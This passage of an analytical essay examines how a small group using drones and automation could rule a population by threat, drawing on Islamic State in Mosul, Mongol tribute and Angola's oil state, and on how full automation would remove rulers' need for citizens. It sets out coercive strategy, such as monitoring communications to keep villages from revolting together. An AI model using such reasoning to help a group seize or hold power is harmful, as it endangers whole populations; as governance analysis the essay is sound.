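A small loyal group would find it easiest to enforce demands that are easy to check. Drones can show whether a square is empty or a lorry of copper has arrived at the port, but not whether an engineer is doing careful work or a village elder has named the right bomber. The group could therefore extract money, raw materials, food and public silence more easily than skilled labour or honest information, which would make an advanced economy worth much less to it than a copper mine.

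A threat also works only if those who obey are spared. If the drones kill 20% of people who disobey and 1% of those who obey, obedience greatly improves a person's chances. But if poor targeting raises the death rate among the obedient to 15%, many people may decide that they might as well fight or flee. Better identification would make terror more effective because the drones would kill fewer people who obey.

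The group's biggest problem is that many people could refuse to obey at once. Suppose 200 villages each pay it $50,000 a year, or $10 million in total. If ten refuse and the group destroys them, it loses 5% of its income and frightens the other 190. If 150 refuse together, destroying them would cost it three-quarters of its income. Each village would like to join a revolt of 150 but not a revolt of ten, so the group has to stop villages from learning what the others intend. Monitoring their communications would help it do that with few people.

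The so-called Islamic State came closer to this kind of rule than most governments. It seized Mosul, an Iraqi city of more than a million people, in June 2014 and used public executions to enforce its orders. Before Iraqi forces began to retake the city in October 2016, American officials estimated that the group had 3,000 to 5,000 fighters there, or at most five for every 1,000 residents. It held the city without robots and with no more than a quarter of the ratio in Malaya. An outside army, rather than an uprising, drove the group out after about nine months of fighting.

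Islamic State did not hold Mosul by terror alone, however. Some residents had resented the Iraqi army and did not mind seeing it leave. Islamic State also took over the city's existing administration by ordering officials back to work, and the government in Baghdad went on paying many of their salaries until mid-2015.

Rule by threat can last much longer when demands are modest and intermediaries are willing to help. Mongol khans took tribute from the Russian principalities for more than two centuries while stationing few troops there. After the early decades, Russian princes collected the tribute for them and kept some of the benefits. The arrangement broke down as the khans' power fragmented and Moscow grew strong enough to refuse. A group with drones could replace part of the princes' work with software that tracks payments, but its threat would still have to stay believable, and its rule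 would last only if no stronger army intervened.

A small loyal group could use present technology to hold a small, isolated population, though only crudely. The group would need many drones, a secure base and people to maintain them, and its victims might obtain drones too. To terrorise a whole country for years, 50 people would need machines that find their own targets, survive attacks and keep working with almost no human help.

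### If the economy no longer needs the population

A population can gain by refusing to work only if the ruler wants its labor. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future automated state with today's rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from oil or similar sources. Such governments need little tax from their citizens and can use that income to keep the army and the elite loyal, so they have less reason to share power. If AI and robots produced most of a country's wealth, its government could be in the same position without oil.

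During the civil war that ended in 2002, Angola's government earned most of its money from offshore oil platforms that the rebels could hardly reach. Losing control of much of the countryside did not bankrupt it, but it still needed a large army to survive. A ruler with income from oil or automated factories would still need people until obedient robots replaced the soldiers.

A group that rules by threat has reason to spare the population mainly because it profits from their work, and full automation would remove that reason. In the example of the 200 villages, a group that earned $1 billion a year from an automated mine would lose 1% of its income if it destroyed all of them. A strike by the villagers would cost it nothing. They could still sabotage the mine or its power lines, and foreign customers might refuse to buy its output.

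A rich ruler might instead pay people to stay quiet, as some oil states do, which could make the population less hostile. The payments would depend on the ruler's goodwill or fear of unrest, because the recipients would have nothing the ruler needed. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that an automated economy could compete with people for land and energy, which would make even basic goods harder to afford.

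A ruler in that position might have the cadre fence off the mines, ports, power stations and data centres and leave everyone else outside, rather than try to hold the population. That would require little administration and few patrols among hostile residents. Most of the remaining work would be guarding, which is easier to automate than patrolling a town.
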